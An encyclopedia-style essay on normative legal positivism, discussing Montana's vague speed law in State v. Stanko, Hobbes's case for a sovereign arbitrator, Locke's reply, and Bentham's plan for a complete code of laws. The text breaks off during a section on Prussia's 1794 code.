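# Normative positivism: the case for law that can be identified without moral judgment

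## What does normative positivism claim?

Normative positivism is the view in the philosophy of law that legislators, judges and other officials ought to make and apply law so that anyone can find out what it requires from public facts, such as what a parliament enacted, without first deciding what is just. It grew out of legal positivism, a tradition that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) was the first to set out in full. Legal positivists hold that whether something is law depends on what people have done or accepted, not on how good it is. Most of them offer this as a description of law, while normative positivists recommend a way of making and applying it, for moral and political reasons. Two prominent recent defenders are the philosophers Tom Campbell, who called his version ethical positivism, and Jeremy Waldron.

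A legislature can, for example, set a numerical speed limit, so that a driver needs only a road sign and a speedometer to know whether she is obeying it. Or it can require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable, as Montana did for many years.

### The Montana speed case

On a Sunday morning in March 1996, Montana highway patrolman Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles along State Highway 200. Stanko drove at a steady 85 miles per hour, and Breidenbach gave him a ticket. The statute required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", a rule usually called "reasonable and prudent", but set no numerical limit. It listed factors to consider, including traffic, brakes, the road's width and surface, and the view ahead. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

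The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes mixed evidence on whether 85 was too fast. The road was dry, the light was good, there was almost no traffic and the car was in excellent condition. But the road was also narrow and hilly, with curves, no shoulders and occasional frost heaves. Breidenbach thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. At the hearing, the court asked Montana's Attorney General what speed would definitely be lawful for a driver in a sound car on a clear day and a dry, quiet road. He answered that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgment. About 190 officers were then on the road, and none had guidelines specifying the speed at which driving became an offence.

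By four votes to three, the court struck down the speed rule as "void for vagueness". Under that doctrine, a criminal statute must let ordinary people understand what it forbids and give those who enforce it enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The majority found that the rule did neither, and that it left police, judges and juries to decide case by case how fast was too fast. Two of the dissenters thought 85 on that road was so plainly unreasonable that Stanko could not complain of vagueness. The third, Chief Justice Turnage, observed that Montanans had driven under the same words since 1955 without apparent difficulty. His point is weaker than it sounds because a national limit of 55 miles per hour applied for about half of those years, from 1974 to 1995, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an account by the local radio station 930 KMPT.

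The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. The later statute, *Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated, sets 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways outside towns, and allows another 10 for overtaking in a passing zone on a two-lane road. At 85, Stanko would now be over the limit even while overtaking, no matter which officer stopped him. The legislature also kept the old standard, so drivers below the maximum must still slow to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. The court had left the separate offences of careless and reckless driving in place.

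### What the driver and the officer have to judge

The case illustrates most of the terms that normative positivists use. *Social facts* are facts about what people and institutions did, said or accept, such as the fact that the Montana legislature passed a certain text in 1955. In *Legal Positivism*, Marmor (2006) points out that "social" is partly a stipulation here, meant to exclude moral and other evaluative facts. Under a *source-based test*, whether something is law depends only on where it came from, not on its merit. Montana's old speed rule easily passed such a test because anyone could find it in the statute book, even though the statute didn't specify whether 85 mph was too fast.

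To answer that, a driver or an officer had to evaluate what was "reasonable", which makes the rule an *evaluative standard*. "Fair" and "due" work the same way. Sometimes the evaluation is a *first-order moral judgment*, a judgment by the person applying the law about what is right or just in the matter at hand.

Applying a standard like "reasonable" need not involve moral judgment. Much of what the word called for on Highway 200 was technical. The majority in *Stanko* remarked that a proper answer would require calculating sight distances and stopping distances for the particular vehicle, which highway engineers usually do before they post a sign. A driver can get those calculations wrong without any moral error. How much a driver may endanger other people in order to arrive sooner is a moral question, and the Montana statute raised it too, because it also forbade drivers to "unduly or unreasonably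 endanger" others. So an objection to evaluative standards may rest on a worry about moral disagreement, or only on a worry about unpredictable answers. The majority worried mostly about unpredictability and the power given to the police.

Moral judgment can enter law at two points. First, an official may need it to decide whether a rule is valid, meaning whether it belongs to the law at all. If a constitution provided that unjust statutes have no legal force, a judge would have to form a view about justice before she could enforce even a plain speed limit of 70. Second, an official may need moral judgment to apply the words of a rule that is clearly valid. Montana's rule raised difficulties only at this second point. Before the court ruled, officers on Highway 200 knew what the statute was but had to work out what it required.

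The case then depended on whether the statute was valid. The justices asked whether it gave a person of ordinary intelligence "fair notice", which is clearly an evaluative question, and they split four to three. The majority used one evaluative standard to strike down another. A normative positivist could welcome Montana's new limits and still be uneasy about how the state got them.

### Description, recommendation and choice of concept

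Three different claims go under the name of positivism, and running them together causes a good deal of trouble.

*Descriptive positivism* is the claim that what counts as law depends on social facts, whether or not this is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the classic formulation, by the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Marmor's more careful statement of the minimum that all positivists share is that working out what the law is does not *necessarily* depend on considering what it ought to be. This leaves room for legal systems in which it sometimes does.

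*Normative positivism* is the claim that law ought to be identifiable by social facts. Waldron (2001), in *Normative (or Ethical) Positivism*, describes it as the thesis that the separability of law and morality, or of legal judgment and moral judgment, is a good thing and perhaps indispensable. Marmor uses P for the descriptive core of positivism and states the normative claim as "it ought to be that P", or something close to P. He adds that since "ought" implies "can", anyone who makes this claim must also accept that a legal system can be run this way, at least to a significant extent. Evidence about how people actually apply rules could count against that possibility.

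A further claim is that people, or at least officials, ought to adopt a concept of law on which social facts settle what the law is. Jiménez (2023), in *Legal Positivism for Legal Officials*, argues on normative grounds that judges and lawyers should do so, partly because a positivist concept fits better with reasonable disagreement and majority rule. How officials think about law is independent of how laws are drafted. A legislature could replace every "reasonable" in its statutes with a number while its judges still held that law is by nature a branch of morality, and judges could accept Jiménez's advice under a code full of evaluative standards. Legal theorists also disagree about whether anyone may choose a concept for its benefits, and in that dispute Marmor and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart favor a morally neutral theory of law.

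None of the three claims entails another. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, shows how someone can hold the descriptive claim alone. Like Waldron, he thought that people hold many conflicting ideas of justice. But *La legitimación iusnaturalista del derecho positivo en I. Kant* (Cubo, 2020) explains that Waldron treats this disagreement as a justification for having enacted law, while Kelsen did not. A descriptive positivist could even regret the facts she describes. And even if it is good for law to rest on social facts, it does not follow that law does rest on them. Marmor treats that inference as a separate view and rejects it.

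Marmor also criticises Campbell for writing that legal positivism, as legal theorists generally understand it, includes a duty on judges to find and apply the law without moral judgment. Marmor replies that whether judges have such a duty is a moral question that only moral grounds can answer. This seems right about descriptive positivism, but it doesn't undermine the normative claim, because normative positivists set out to supply those grounds.

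Even if descriptive positivism is true and law already rests on social facts, normative positivists still have something to recommend. What they recommend depends on a dispute among descriptive positivists, which Spaak and Mindus summarise in *Introduction*. *Inclusive* positivists accept that a legal system can adopt moral criteria of validity, provided that the criteria have a basis in social fact, such as an accepted practice among judges. On this view, normative positivists are advising the makers of constitutions not to adopt such criteria. *Exclusive* positivists deny that moral criteria can ever settle what the law already is. They say that when a constitution or statute refers to a moral value, it gives the judge a power to create new law. On this view, normative positivists are saying that legislators should hand out less of that power and judges should be slow to claim it. On either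 view, Montana had a choice between "reasonable" and 70, and descriptive positivism had no bearing on which was better.

### Is the view self-defeating?

Normative positivists argue on moral grounds that officials should identify the law without making moral judgments. In his 1996 article "Kant's Legal Positivism", Waldron distinguished the value judgments a person uses to identify a law from those that support an arrangement in which people identify law without value judgments. Someone can consistently use value judgments to defend such an arrangement while excluding them from the identification of law.

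Speed limits are an example. A Montana legislator who prefers 70 to 80 has to weigh deaths and injuries against hours of travel. A voter who wants a numerical limit, whatever the number, because she distrusts the discretion of 190 patrol officers is making a moral judgment about how the state should treat drivers. Such judgments can justify the limit, but an officer with a radar gun can apply it without making them. He only has to know that the legislature enacted 70 and that the car is doing 85.

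It takes some discipline to keep the reasons for having a rule separate from the test of what it requires. If officers asked at each stop whether enforcing the numerical limit would serve the fairness and predictability that people wanted from it, those reasons would become tests of what the law required, and drivers would be in roughly Stanko's position. So the normative positivist has to ask officials to set those reasons aside while they apply the rule, though they may consider them again as voters or when someone proposes an amendment. Whether it is wise to ask this of them is open to argument. Waldron's distinction shows that the view is coherent, but a critic can accept that and still find the moral case for it weak.

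### Justice, obedience and the legislator's job

Identifying a rule as law does not imply that it is just or that anyone must obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no legal positivist takes a law's validity to establish that subjects should obey it or that judges should apply it. Bentham and Austin, as utilitarians, held that the question depends on consequences and accepted that disobedience is sometimes fully justified. Hart recognised only a provisional duty to obey, based on fairness and limited by it. Joseph Raz, another leading positivist of the twentieth century, denied even a provisional general duty, including in a just state. Normative positivists say more in favour of compliance than these writers need to, because the benefits they hope for will not appear if officials ignore the rules whenever they disagree with them. This gives officials a reason to comply,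 but its strength varies with the legal system and the rule. A judge can recognise a monstrous statute as valid law by a source-based test and then refuse, on moral grounds, to apply it.

Lawyers sometimes use "positivist" as an insult for someone who believes that law is always clear and that officials should apply it rigorously, however pointless or wrong it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone ever held this view. Normative positivism comes closer to it than descriptive positivism does, but its defenders start by observing that law is often unclear. They complain that legislators and judges could make it clearer and frequently choose not to.

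Normative positivists leave legislators free to use moral judgment. Waldron (1999), in *Kant's positivism*, takes the example of a community divided over whether a parent may leave a surviving child nothing in a will. Some citizens say that the property was the parent's to dispose of. Others say that a dead person's preferences count for less than the welfare of dependants. This is a disagreement about justice, so legislators must think about justice to take part in it. But the community needs one position on what owners may do, even if its members continue to disagree. Once the legislature has voted, a judge deciding a dispute over a will can look up which side won. The citizens who lost can still call the law unjust and campaign to change it.

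## Why did Hobbes deny subjects the right to judge whether laws are just?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) made a similar but far harsher case about 350 years before Waldron. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the victors of the English civil war executed Charles I. In it he argued that if subjects obey only the laws they judge to be just, they have no law in common and sooner or later they fight. He concluded that they should treat the commands of the *sovereign*, the person or assembly with supreme power in a state, as the standard of just and unjust.

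### The arbitrator argument

Hobbes starts from the fact that people judge good and evil differently. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* he says this is because people call whatever they desire "good" and whatever they hate "evil", so there is no common rule of good and evil in the objects themselves. The next step in his argument doesn't depend on this theory of value, which many people reject.

In chapter 5, *Of Reason and Science*, Hobbes compares disputes in general with disputes over accounts. He says that reason, like arithmetic, has right answers, but anyone can add up wrongly, experts included, and a sum doesn't become correct because many people approve it. If two merchants reach different totals and each is sure of his own, neither man's reasoning is by nature the standard for settling the matter. Unless they agree to accept an arbitrator's reckoning, they will come to blows or leave the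 matter undecided, and Hobbes thinks the same is true "in all debates of what kind soever". He says that people who demand that "right reason" should decide usually mean their own, and he compares them to a card player who, once trumps have been turned, wants to use as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

Arbitration ends the merchants' dispute, but the arbitrator can get the sum wrong too.

Hobbes applies this to law in chapter 29, where he lists the "seditious doctrines" that destroy states. Two of them are that every private person is judge of good and evil actions, and that acting against one's conscience is always a sin. He says that a conscience is only a person's judgment and can be mistaken. People living outside any state have nothing else to go by, but subjects have already undertaken to follow the law, which Hobbes calls "the public conscience". If subjects check each law against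 their private consciences before obeying it, the sovereign's decision cannot settle their disagreements, just as the arbitrator could not settle the merchants' dispute if each merchant had agreed to accept his total only if it matched their own.

This is a good reason why a ruling can't depend on both sides agreeing with it, but a weaker reason why subjects may never refuse to obey. If people obeyed laws they thought mistaken or somewhat unjust, and refused only those they found monstrous, most disputes would still end with the ruling. Hobbes could reply that in a civil war each side finds the other's laws monstrous. That was a serious point in 1651, but it is a claim about how people behave, and it will be truer of some societies than others. The merchants also choose their arbitrator, and only for one dispute, whereas a sovereign rules on every dispute indefinitely. Hobbes counts subjects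 as having agreed to this even when they promised obedience to a conqueror to save their lives.

The ban applies mainly to conduct. Hobbes leaves subjects to their own judgment where no law applies, and he accepts that no human command can control what they believe.

### Seals, registers and appointed judges

If subjects must obey the law without weighing its merits, they need some other way to tell what it is. In chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes defines civil law as the rules that the state has commanded each subject to use in distinguishing right from wrong, "by word, writing, or other sufficient sign of the will". A command is law only for people who can learn of it, and he excuses anyone who could not through no fault of their own. Subjects also need signs that a law came from the sovereign, such as public registers and seals, because powerful private men can publish what they like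 and call it law. These signs are only evidence of the sovereign's command, which is what makes the rule law. Hobbes says that a man who is unsure whether a planned act would break a written law ought to check the register first.

All this amounts to a source-based test. But written words still need interpretation. Hobbes thought that short laws are easily misread because a word or two may have several meanings, and that long laws are worse because they contain more words. So he held that only interpreters appointed by the sovereign may say with authority what a law means. Otherwise, a crafty interpreter could give a law a meaning the sovereign never intended, and in effect become the legislator. Hobbes said that even his own writing about the moral virtues, which he considered evident truth, was not law merely because it was true.

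The appointed judge, however, does a good deal of moral reasoning. He must presume that the sovereign intended *equity*, or fairness, and fill gaps in the text accordingly. Hobbes imagines a statute that restores a house to anyone thrown out of it by force. A man carelessly leaves his house empty, and when he returns, intruders keep him out by force. Hobbes says the law protects him even though its words don't cover his case, because the legislator cannot have meant to leave him without a remedy. A judge may use a bad result as a clue to what a law means, but he may not rule against the law because of it.

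Hobbes thus does not let subjects use their moral judgment to decide whether a written rule is law, but he expects judges to use theirs when they apply it. He could have accepted Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed rule so long as a judge with a valid commission made the final decision. That decision would have settled Stanko's case, but Stanko still would not have known beforehand how fast he could drive. A normative positivist who wants predictable law therefore needs more than the arbitrator argument.

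### Authority against the wisdom of judges

Sir Edward Coke (1552–1634), a chief justice and the leading authority on the common law, gave judges a larger role. The common law was the law English judges had built up through their decisions, and Coke described law as an "artificial perfection of reason" that lawyers acquire by long study and experience. Hobbes attacks him by name in *Of Civil Laws*. Long study can confirm mistakes, he says, and people who study equally hard for equally long still reach different conclusions. If so, referring the merchants' quarrel to learned lawyers would not settle it, because the lawyers would disagree too.

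Hobbes returned to Coke in *A Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws of England*, published in 1681, after his death. The philosopher in the dialogue says, "It is not wisdom, but authority that makes a law," and adds that kings made England's laws in consultation with parliaments that included few learned lawyers.

Hobbes wanted judges to be wise. In *Leviathan* he asks that they understand equity, care little for riches, put aside anger and compassion, and listen patiently. He observes that the House of Lords and ordinary juries decided difficult cases with little legal training. But he claims that wisdom doesn't give anyone's opinion the force of law. Even a properly appointed judge's ruling binds only the parties to the case, and a later judge who finds it inequitable should decide differently. Bentham, who wanted a written code, later attacked judge-made law too.

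### Good laws and just laws

In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes says that "no law can be unjust" because subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does, and nobody can complain of injustice in what he has agreed to. He compares laws to the rules that players accept before a game.

Hobbes still accepts that a law can be bad. A good law, he says, is "needful" for the good of the people and "perspicuous", or clear. He likens laws to hedges, which people plant to keep travellers on the road and not to stop them. A law that benefits only the sovereign is not a good law, and unnecessary laws are "traps for money". A subject can therefore believe that a tax is useless and badly explained while accepting that he has to pay it. Austin later drew a similar distinction between a law's existence and its merit.

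Hobbes leaves subjects little room to say such things aloud. In the same chapter, the sovereign appoints teachers and examines doctrines, and subjects learn that speaking evil of the sovereign or disputing his power is a great fault. The sovereign must respect equity as much as the humblest subject must, but he answers for it only to God. Nelson (2020), in *Hobbes's third jurisprudence*, finds a paradox here, because Hobbes both affirms and denies that a sovereign can fail to do justice. Hobbes makes his position consistent in chapter 18 by saying that a sovereign can commit iniquity but not injustice, since injustice means breaking a covenant and the sovereign made none with his subjects.

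### Locke's objection

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke agreed that people need government because they judge badly in their own cases. But he pointed out that an absolute monarch also judges in his own case, with an army behind him and nobody above him to hear an appeal. Locke mocked the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions.

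He did not name Hobbes there, but the objection applies well to Hobbes. Miller Politics' *Hobbes's Natural Rights and Laws* lists among Hobbes's own laws of nature the duties to submit controversies to an arbitrator and not to judge one's own cause. When a subject complains that the sovereign has wrongly taken his land, the sovereign is both the arbitrator and a party to the dispute.

Hobbes answers in chapter 29 that a judge who could punish the sovereign would be the new sovereign and would need a judge in turn, "and so continually without end". This regress shows that somebody's decision has to be final on any given question, but not that the same body must have the final say on every question or keep it forever. A court can have the last word on whether a statute is valid, a legislature on the rate of tax, and voters on who sits in the legislature. Hobbes thought that divided powers destroy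 each other, and the English civil war of the 1640s gave him some reason to think so, but the United States has divided them for more than two centuries, though it has also had one civil war. Nelson makes the related argument that Hobbes doesn't adequately defend the sovereign's position as sole authority over the reasons that people can share in public, especially in an emergency that everyone can see.

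Locke's alternative has a drawback too, because it lets the people judge whether their rulers have betrayed their trust. This brings back private judgment in the gravest cases, where Hobbes most feared it. Locke replied that people put up with a good deal before they rebel.

Hobbes could not remove private judgment entirely. In chapter 21 he allows a subject to disobey an order to kill himself, wound himself or stop resisting attackers, even if the sovereign has justly condemned him. In a passage from chapter 14 quoted on a Pomona College page on Hobbes, he notes that criminals are led to execution by armed men, since everyone expects the criminals to resist even though they consented to the law that condemns them. And once a sovereign has finally lost a war and can't protect his subjects, they may seek protection wherever they can find it. In these cases subjects have to decide for themselves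 whether they are in danger. That is a different question from whether the law is just, so the exceptions don't contradict the main argument, but a frightened subject may still disagree with his sovereign about the danger.

### Was Hobbes a positivist?

Many commentators have treated Hobbes as the founder of legal positivism. Others place him among the natural lawyers, who hold that law depends in some way on moral truth. Murphy (2013) argues in *Hobbes (and Austin, and Aquinas) on Law as Command of the Sovereign* that Hobbes's theory is fundamentally close to that of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and that its resemblance to Austin's is superficial. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus emphasises the laws of nature that Hobbes addresses to legislators and judges, which he thinks commit a sovereign who governs through law to moral constraints. Nelson reports no consensus and proposes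 a third reading, that Hobbes was a legal pragmatist who valued stability above moral excellence.

A case in *Of Civil Laws* gives the natural-law reading some support. A "great lawyer" had written that an innocent man who fled from a felony charge and was later acquitted would still forfeit his goods because he fled. Hobbes replies that this "is no law of England", because it punishes the innocent and no series of earlier judgments can make that law. But he also says that a written law could forbid innocent men to flee and punish them for it. In this example, equity overrides a rule that rests only on judges' opinions but would not override a statute on the same subject.

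Janse (2002), in *Was Hobbes een rechtspositivist?*, separates the question of whether Hobbes counted every sovereign command as law, whatever its content, from the question of whether that would make him a positivist. Even if Hobbes did count every such command as law, his view could still rest on a moral theory. He held that keeping covenants is a law of nature and that subjects have covenanted to obey, so he had a moral reason for telling them to identify law by its source. Normative positivists reason in the same way, but Hobbes departs from them where he tells judges to complete the law from their own sense of equity.

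### Publicity and the surviving argument

Waldron (2001), in *Hobbes and the principle of publicity*, argues that Hobbes wanted subjects to understand the true basis of the sovereign's claims as well as obey him. One reason is respect for individual reason, and the other is that Hobbes's account of political obligation is so counter-intuitive that people who misunderstood it would not behave as it requires. In a 2002 chapter with the same title, Waldron distinguishes publicity for particular laws from publicity for the whole apparatus of state authority, and finds both in Hobbes. On this reading, legislators should explain why they made each law, and subjects should be able to follow the argument for having a sovereign at all. Hobbes complained that perhaps not one Englishman in ten thousand knew what right anyone had to command him.

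The first of Waldron's reasons is easier to accept than the second. In chapter 30 Hobbes also compares the minds of common people to "clean paper", ready for whatever public authority prints on them, which does not suggest much respect for their reason. Still, he thought that subjects could learn the argument and that a state was safer when they had.

Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, separates Hobbes's absolutism and hostility to democracy from ideas that later liberals built on, such as consent and natural rights. The arbitrator argument can likewise be separated from his absolutism. People who disagree about justice need a public answer to act on before they reach agreement, but this doesn't require an absolute sovereign. The merchants could appoint a panel of three, limit what it may decide, replace it the next year, and criticize its award while still paying what they owe. An elected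 legislature can do the same job for a state, and Waldron's case for enacted law is a democratic version of this argument.

Hobbes also meant absolute sovereignty to settle disputes over who the arbitrator is and whether it has exceeded its powers. States without an absolute sovereign have to leave such disputes to courts and elections, which work only while the losers accept the result.

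## What did Bentham want from a code of laws?

Jeremy Bentham wanted people to criticise the law as much as they liked, and he wanted a written code so complete that judges would have almost nothing to add. Hobbes, by contrast, had discouraged subjects from speaking against the law and expected judges to complete it from their own sense of fairness. Bentham worked on his code for most of his adult life. No government adopted it, but several tried parts of the same idea.

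### The expositor and the censor

Alfange's *Jeremy Bentham and the Codification of Law* (1969) describes how Bentham, at sixteen, heard William Blackstone lecture on English law at Oxford and immediately disliked the lectures. Blackstone turned them into his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which soon became the most widely read book on the subject. In his first published work, *A Fragment on Government* (1776), Bentham attacked a few pages of the introduction to the *Commentaries*.

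In the preface Bentham says that anyone who writes about law takes on one of two roles. The *expositor* explains what the law is, and the *censor* says what it ought to be. A censor in this sense may praise a law as well as condemn it. The expositor states facts about what legislators and judges have done, and these facts differ from country to country. The censor gives reasons, which Bentham thought were much the same everywhere. He called the two kinds of work expository and censorial jurisprudence.

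Blackstone had undertaken only to explain English law. Bentham did not object to his judging it too, provided he did so impartially, but complained that he kept passing from explaining the law to defending it. According to Bentham, Blackstone set out the laws that punished peaceable Christians for worshipping according to their consciences, and then declared that "every thing is as it should be". A student who rightly trusts Blackstone about what the statutes forbid may then trust him about whether they should forbid it. Bentham also held that a writer who repeats someone else's bad reason for a law without comment makes it his own. He admitted, however, that Blackstone gave good reasons for some good laws and pointed out real faults in trial by jury.

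Bentham's motto for a good citizen under "a government of Laws" was "To obey punctually; to censure freely." It separates what the law requires from whether to obey it and whether to criticize it, three questions that Blackstone's readers could easily confuse. A religious dissenter in 1776 could look up what the statutes on worship required without first deciding whether to go to chapel on Sunday anyway or whether to petition Parliament for repeal. Bentham thought free criticism was fairly safe, because an unfounded attack on a useful law only prompts its supporters to explain why it is useful.

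"Punctually" sounds absolute, but later in the same book Bentham says that subjects may resist when they expect resistance to do less harm than submission. So Bentham, like Locke, leaves people to judge for themselves whether to obey. But he rejected the claim that a bad statute is not law. Alfange connects this with Bentham's attack on natural rights, which Bentham called "nonsense upon stilts". If anyone could declare a statute void because it conflicted with a natural right, nobody could rely on statutes. Bentham said that "hunger is not bread", meaning that the lack of a right may be a good reason to create it but does not show that it already exists.

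It is less clear that Bentham kept his own exposition free of evaluation. He wanted expositors to drop technical headings such as "felonies" and sort offences by the harm they do, for example to health or property. A law against harmless conduct would then have no obvious place, which would make readers suspicious of it. He hoped that one table could show both the law as it is and, in outline, the law as it ought to be. Perreau-Saussine (2004) argues that Bentham bases expository as well as censorial judgments on the principle of utility, which judges actions by their effect on happiness. Bentham could partly reply that a statute against harmless worship would still be law even if it fitted nowhere in his table, because Parliament enacted it. He uses utility to classify laws, not to decide which rules are laws. But an expositor who adopts the table is still arguing for reform through his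 chapter headings, even if he does so openly.

### Dog-law

In a 1792 address to a Middlesex grand jury, Sir William Ashhurst, a judge of the Court of King's Bench, condemned the French Revolution and praised English law. Bentham wrote a reply, *Truth versus Ashhurst*, that December but did not publish it until 1823. It contains his best-known attack on the common law, in which he says that judges make law for people the way a man makes law for his dog. To break the dog of a habit, the man waits until it does the thing and then beats it. Judges, Bentham says, also give no warning beforehand, and when someone does what they think he should not have done, they hang him. Everyone else has to work out the rule by watching whom the judges hang, whom they send to jail and whose goods they seize.

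Bentham also said that judges refused to publish their proceedings and treated anyone else who published them as guilty of contempt of court. Alfange calls this less than fair. By the middle of the eighteenth century, reporters had stopped asking judges for formal permission to publish, although judges sometimes pressed them to leave a case out.

The rest of the comparison is stronger, though it works best for the first case of its kind. Once a court has punished one man and the law reports have described the case, the next man has some warning, but less than a statute would give him, because a later judge can find that his case differs from the first. People in 1792 also already knew that English judges punished murder. The surprises came in borderline cases and from the law's many technicalities.

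Bentham disliked having to wait for an official's reaction to find out what a rule required. A vague statute can make people wait as easily as a judge can. Montana's speed rule had been in the statute book for four decades when Rudy Stanko learned from a ticket that 85 miles per hour was too fast.

### Why he called common law a fiction

Bentham also doubted that the common law existed in the way lawyers said it did. He thought of a law as the expressed will of someone with power to command. Blackstone had described both statute and common law as rules "prescribed" to the inhabitants of the kingdom. In a manuscript that Alfange quotes, Bentham asks where anyone had prescribed the common law, who had expressed it and whose will it was.

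When a judge orders Smith to pay Jones for a borrowed horse that died, the judge commands only Smith. Lawyers then infer a general rule from the case. One may infer that anyone who borrows a horse must pay if it dies, while another may infer that only borrowers who rode carelessly must pay. No legislator chose between the two wordings. Bentham therefore called the common law a fictitious composition with "no known person for its author, no known assemblage of words for its substance" in the preface to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789).

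Bentham meant that the common law has no authoritative text for a citizen to look up, so anyone who states one of its rules is offering a conjecture about past decisions. He was not denying that its punishments were real. People were hanged under the common law, and lawyers could often predict what a court would do. When Blackstone mocked the emperor Caligula for writing his laws in tiny letters and hanging them on high pillars, Bentham replied that Caligula had at least hung them up.

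### The design of the Pannomion

Bentham's remedy was a *Pannomion*, a word he made from the Greek for "all" and "law". *Pannomial Fragments* defines it as an all-comprehensive collection of law, and gives the greatest happiness of the whole community as its only proper end. It would cover constitutional, civil, penal and procedural law, and nothing outside it would have legal force. If judges could add to the code, a citizen who had read all of it could still be held to a rule that wasn't in it.

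Bentham thought the law's most important task was to protect people's expectations. A farmer sows because he expects to keep the crop, and Bentham believed that disappointing a settled expectation causes an especially sharp pain. People can form expectations about the law only if they can obtain and understand it, so he proposed rules for drafting, which Alfange sets out. Sentences should be short. The drafter should avoid technical terms where possible, define the rest in common words, and always express the same idea in the same words. Each provision should cover everything the legislator means it to cover and nothing else. For example, a murder law that punished "whosoever draws blood" would apply to surgeons but not to stranglers.

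Bentham hoped that a father could then teach the code to his children without help. For people who would never read a whole code, he suggested shorter codes for particular occupations, and contract paper with the relevant law printed in its margins.

Bentham wanted each provision to come with its reasons. The full title of his *Codification proposal, addressed by Jeremy Bentham to all nations professing liberal opinions* describes "an accompaniment of reasons" showing why each arrangement serves the greatest happiness. Giving reasons makes rules easier to remember, forces the legislator to justify himself, and gives the censor something definite to attack. The expositor's text and the censor's argument would appear on the same page but be clearly separated, as Bentham thought they were not in Blackstone.

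When the code was silent or obscure, the judge would refer the question to the legislature. According to Alfange, the judge could interpret the code himself only where the legislature's will was clear but haste or careless wording had kept the text from expressing it. Alfange calls the judge's task "largely mechanical or clerical". Some people now hope to make legal decisions in a similar way by writing statutes as computer code. Bentham would also have barred lawyers from becoming judges. He suspected them of keeping the law obscure to earn fees, in a business he called "Judge & Co."

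Bentham expected a sound code to need little amendment. He said legislators should revise it once in a hundred years to replace obsolete words. He allowed for differences of climate and custom between countries, but his examples of the changes they would require are mostly trivial. His expectation was optimistic even then. A code written in 1800 would have had no provisions on railways by 1850, and if the legislature had waited a hundred years to revise it, judges would have had many questions to refer to the legislature.

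### The offer to Madison

Bentham cared more about whether his code came into force than where. In 1779 he told his brother, who was travelling to Russia, to lie in wait for Catherine the Great in the streets if necessary and throw Bentham's note in her face.

Bentham's most famous offer went to James Madison, then president of the United States. Leslie Stephen, in *Bentham's Life*, reports that in 1811 Bentham asked Madison's permission to construct a Pannomion for the country, and also pressed the idea on the governor of Pennsylvania. The archive catalogue AIM25 lists a corrected draft of the letter to Madison among Bentham's papers. Madison replied only in 1816, after the war with Britain, and declined, saying that accepting would fall outside his functions as president. His objection had some merit, because most American private and criminal law belonged to the states.

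Bentham printed the correspondence in *Papers relative to Codification and Public Instruction* (1817). In *Codification Offer*, a manuscript of May 1821, he extended the offer to "any nation on the globe", free of charge. Edward Livingston, who drafted a penal code for Louisiana in the 1820s, credited Bentham with inspiring it, but the state never enacted the code.

Some American lawyers wanted a more modest code. An 1882 publication, *Codification of the common law letter of Jeremy Bentham*, reprints most of Bentham's 1817 letter on completeness alongside a report by the judge Joseph Story and his fellow commissioners in Massachusetts. The commissioners favoured codifying the settled parts of the common law that people used every day, but advised against codifying all of it. Their plan would have made much of the law easier to find, but it would have let judges keep developing the rest case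 by case, the practice Bentham most wanted to stop.

### Would Bentham's judges reason from utility?

Gerald Postema, in *Bentham and the Common Law Tradition* (1986), challenged the picture of the mechanical judge. Bentham wanted fixed public rules because people rely on them, but he also judged every act by its effect on happiness, and following even a well-drafted rule will sometimes do more harm than good. Postema's solution to this conflict was that the code would guide citizens, while judges would decide each case by asking what was best overall. They would nearly always reach the code's answer, because disappointing people who had relied on it is a serious harm. The public would keep judges honest by watching them and demanding reasons.

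Suppose the code requires two witnesses to a will, and a dying sailor leaves his savings to a friend with only one witness aboard. A judge who applies the code mechanically would give the money to the sailor's cousins. Postema's judge would ask whether the cousins had counted on the money, and how much confidence other people would lose in the rule if he made an exception. If nobody had counted on the money and the exception wouldn't weaken anyone's confidence in the rule, he could let the friend have it.

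Postema drew support from Bentham's writings on procedure, which give judges a good deal of latitude, and from his late *Constitutional Code*. Under the Code, a judge who thinks a provision is doing harm may suspend its execution and propose an amendment, which takes effect unless the legislature objects in time.

John Dinwiddy replied in "Adjudication under Bentham's Pannomion" (1989) that the latitude belonged mainly to procedure. He argued that on matters such as wills and theft, Bentham expected judges to apply the code and send their objections to the legislature. Paul Kelly, in *Utilitarianism and Distributive Justice* (1990), questioned whether utility would require a judge to calculate afresh in each case, since Bentham put so much weight on secure expectations. A utilitarian has a reason to hold judges to the rules if people are happier when judges follow them.

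The amendment procedure seems to favour Dinwiddy. A judge who could simply decide for the sailor's friend would have little need to propose a change in the law. The power to suspend a provision is better evidence for Postema, because a judge who uses it acts, at least temporarily, on his own view of what is best.

The dispute matters for normative positivism because a citizen can find the code without moral judgment on both readings, but on Postema's she can't be sure a court will apply it. She has to guess how a judge would weigh her case, and the judge can treat the printed reasons, which were meant to help her understand the rule, as grounds for an exception to it. Tom Campbell, who later revived Bentham's program, wanted judges to keep to the text.

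### What happened when governments tried codes

Prussia's General State Laws of 1794 came closest in extent to the code Bentham wanted. Frederick the Great, who had ordered the work, complained about how thick a draft was. The finished code had more than 19,000 sections. One required a healthy mother to breastfeed her child, and the next let the father decide for how long.

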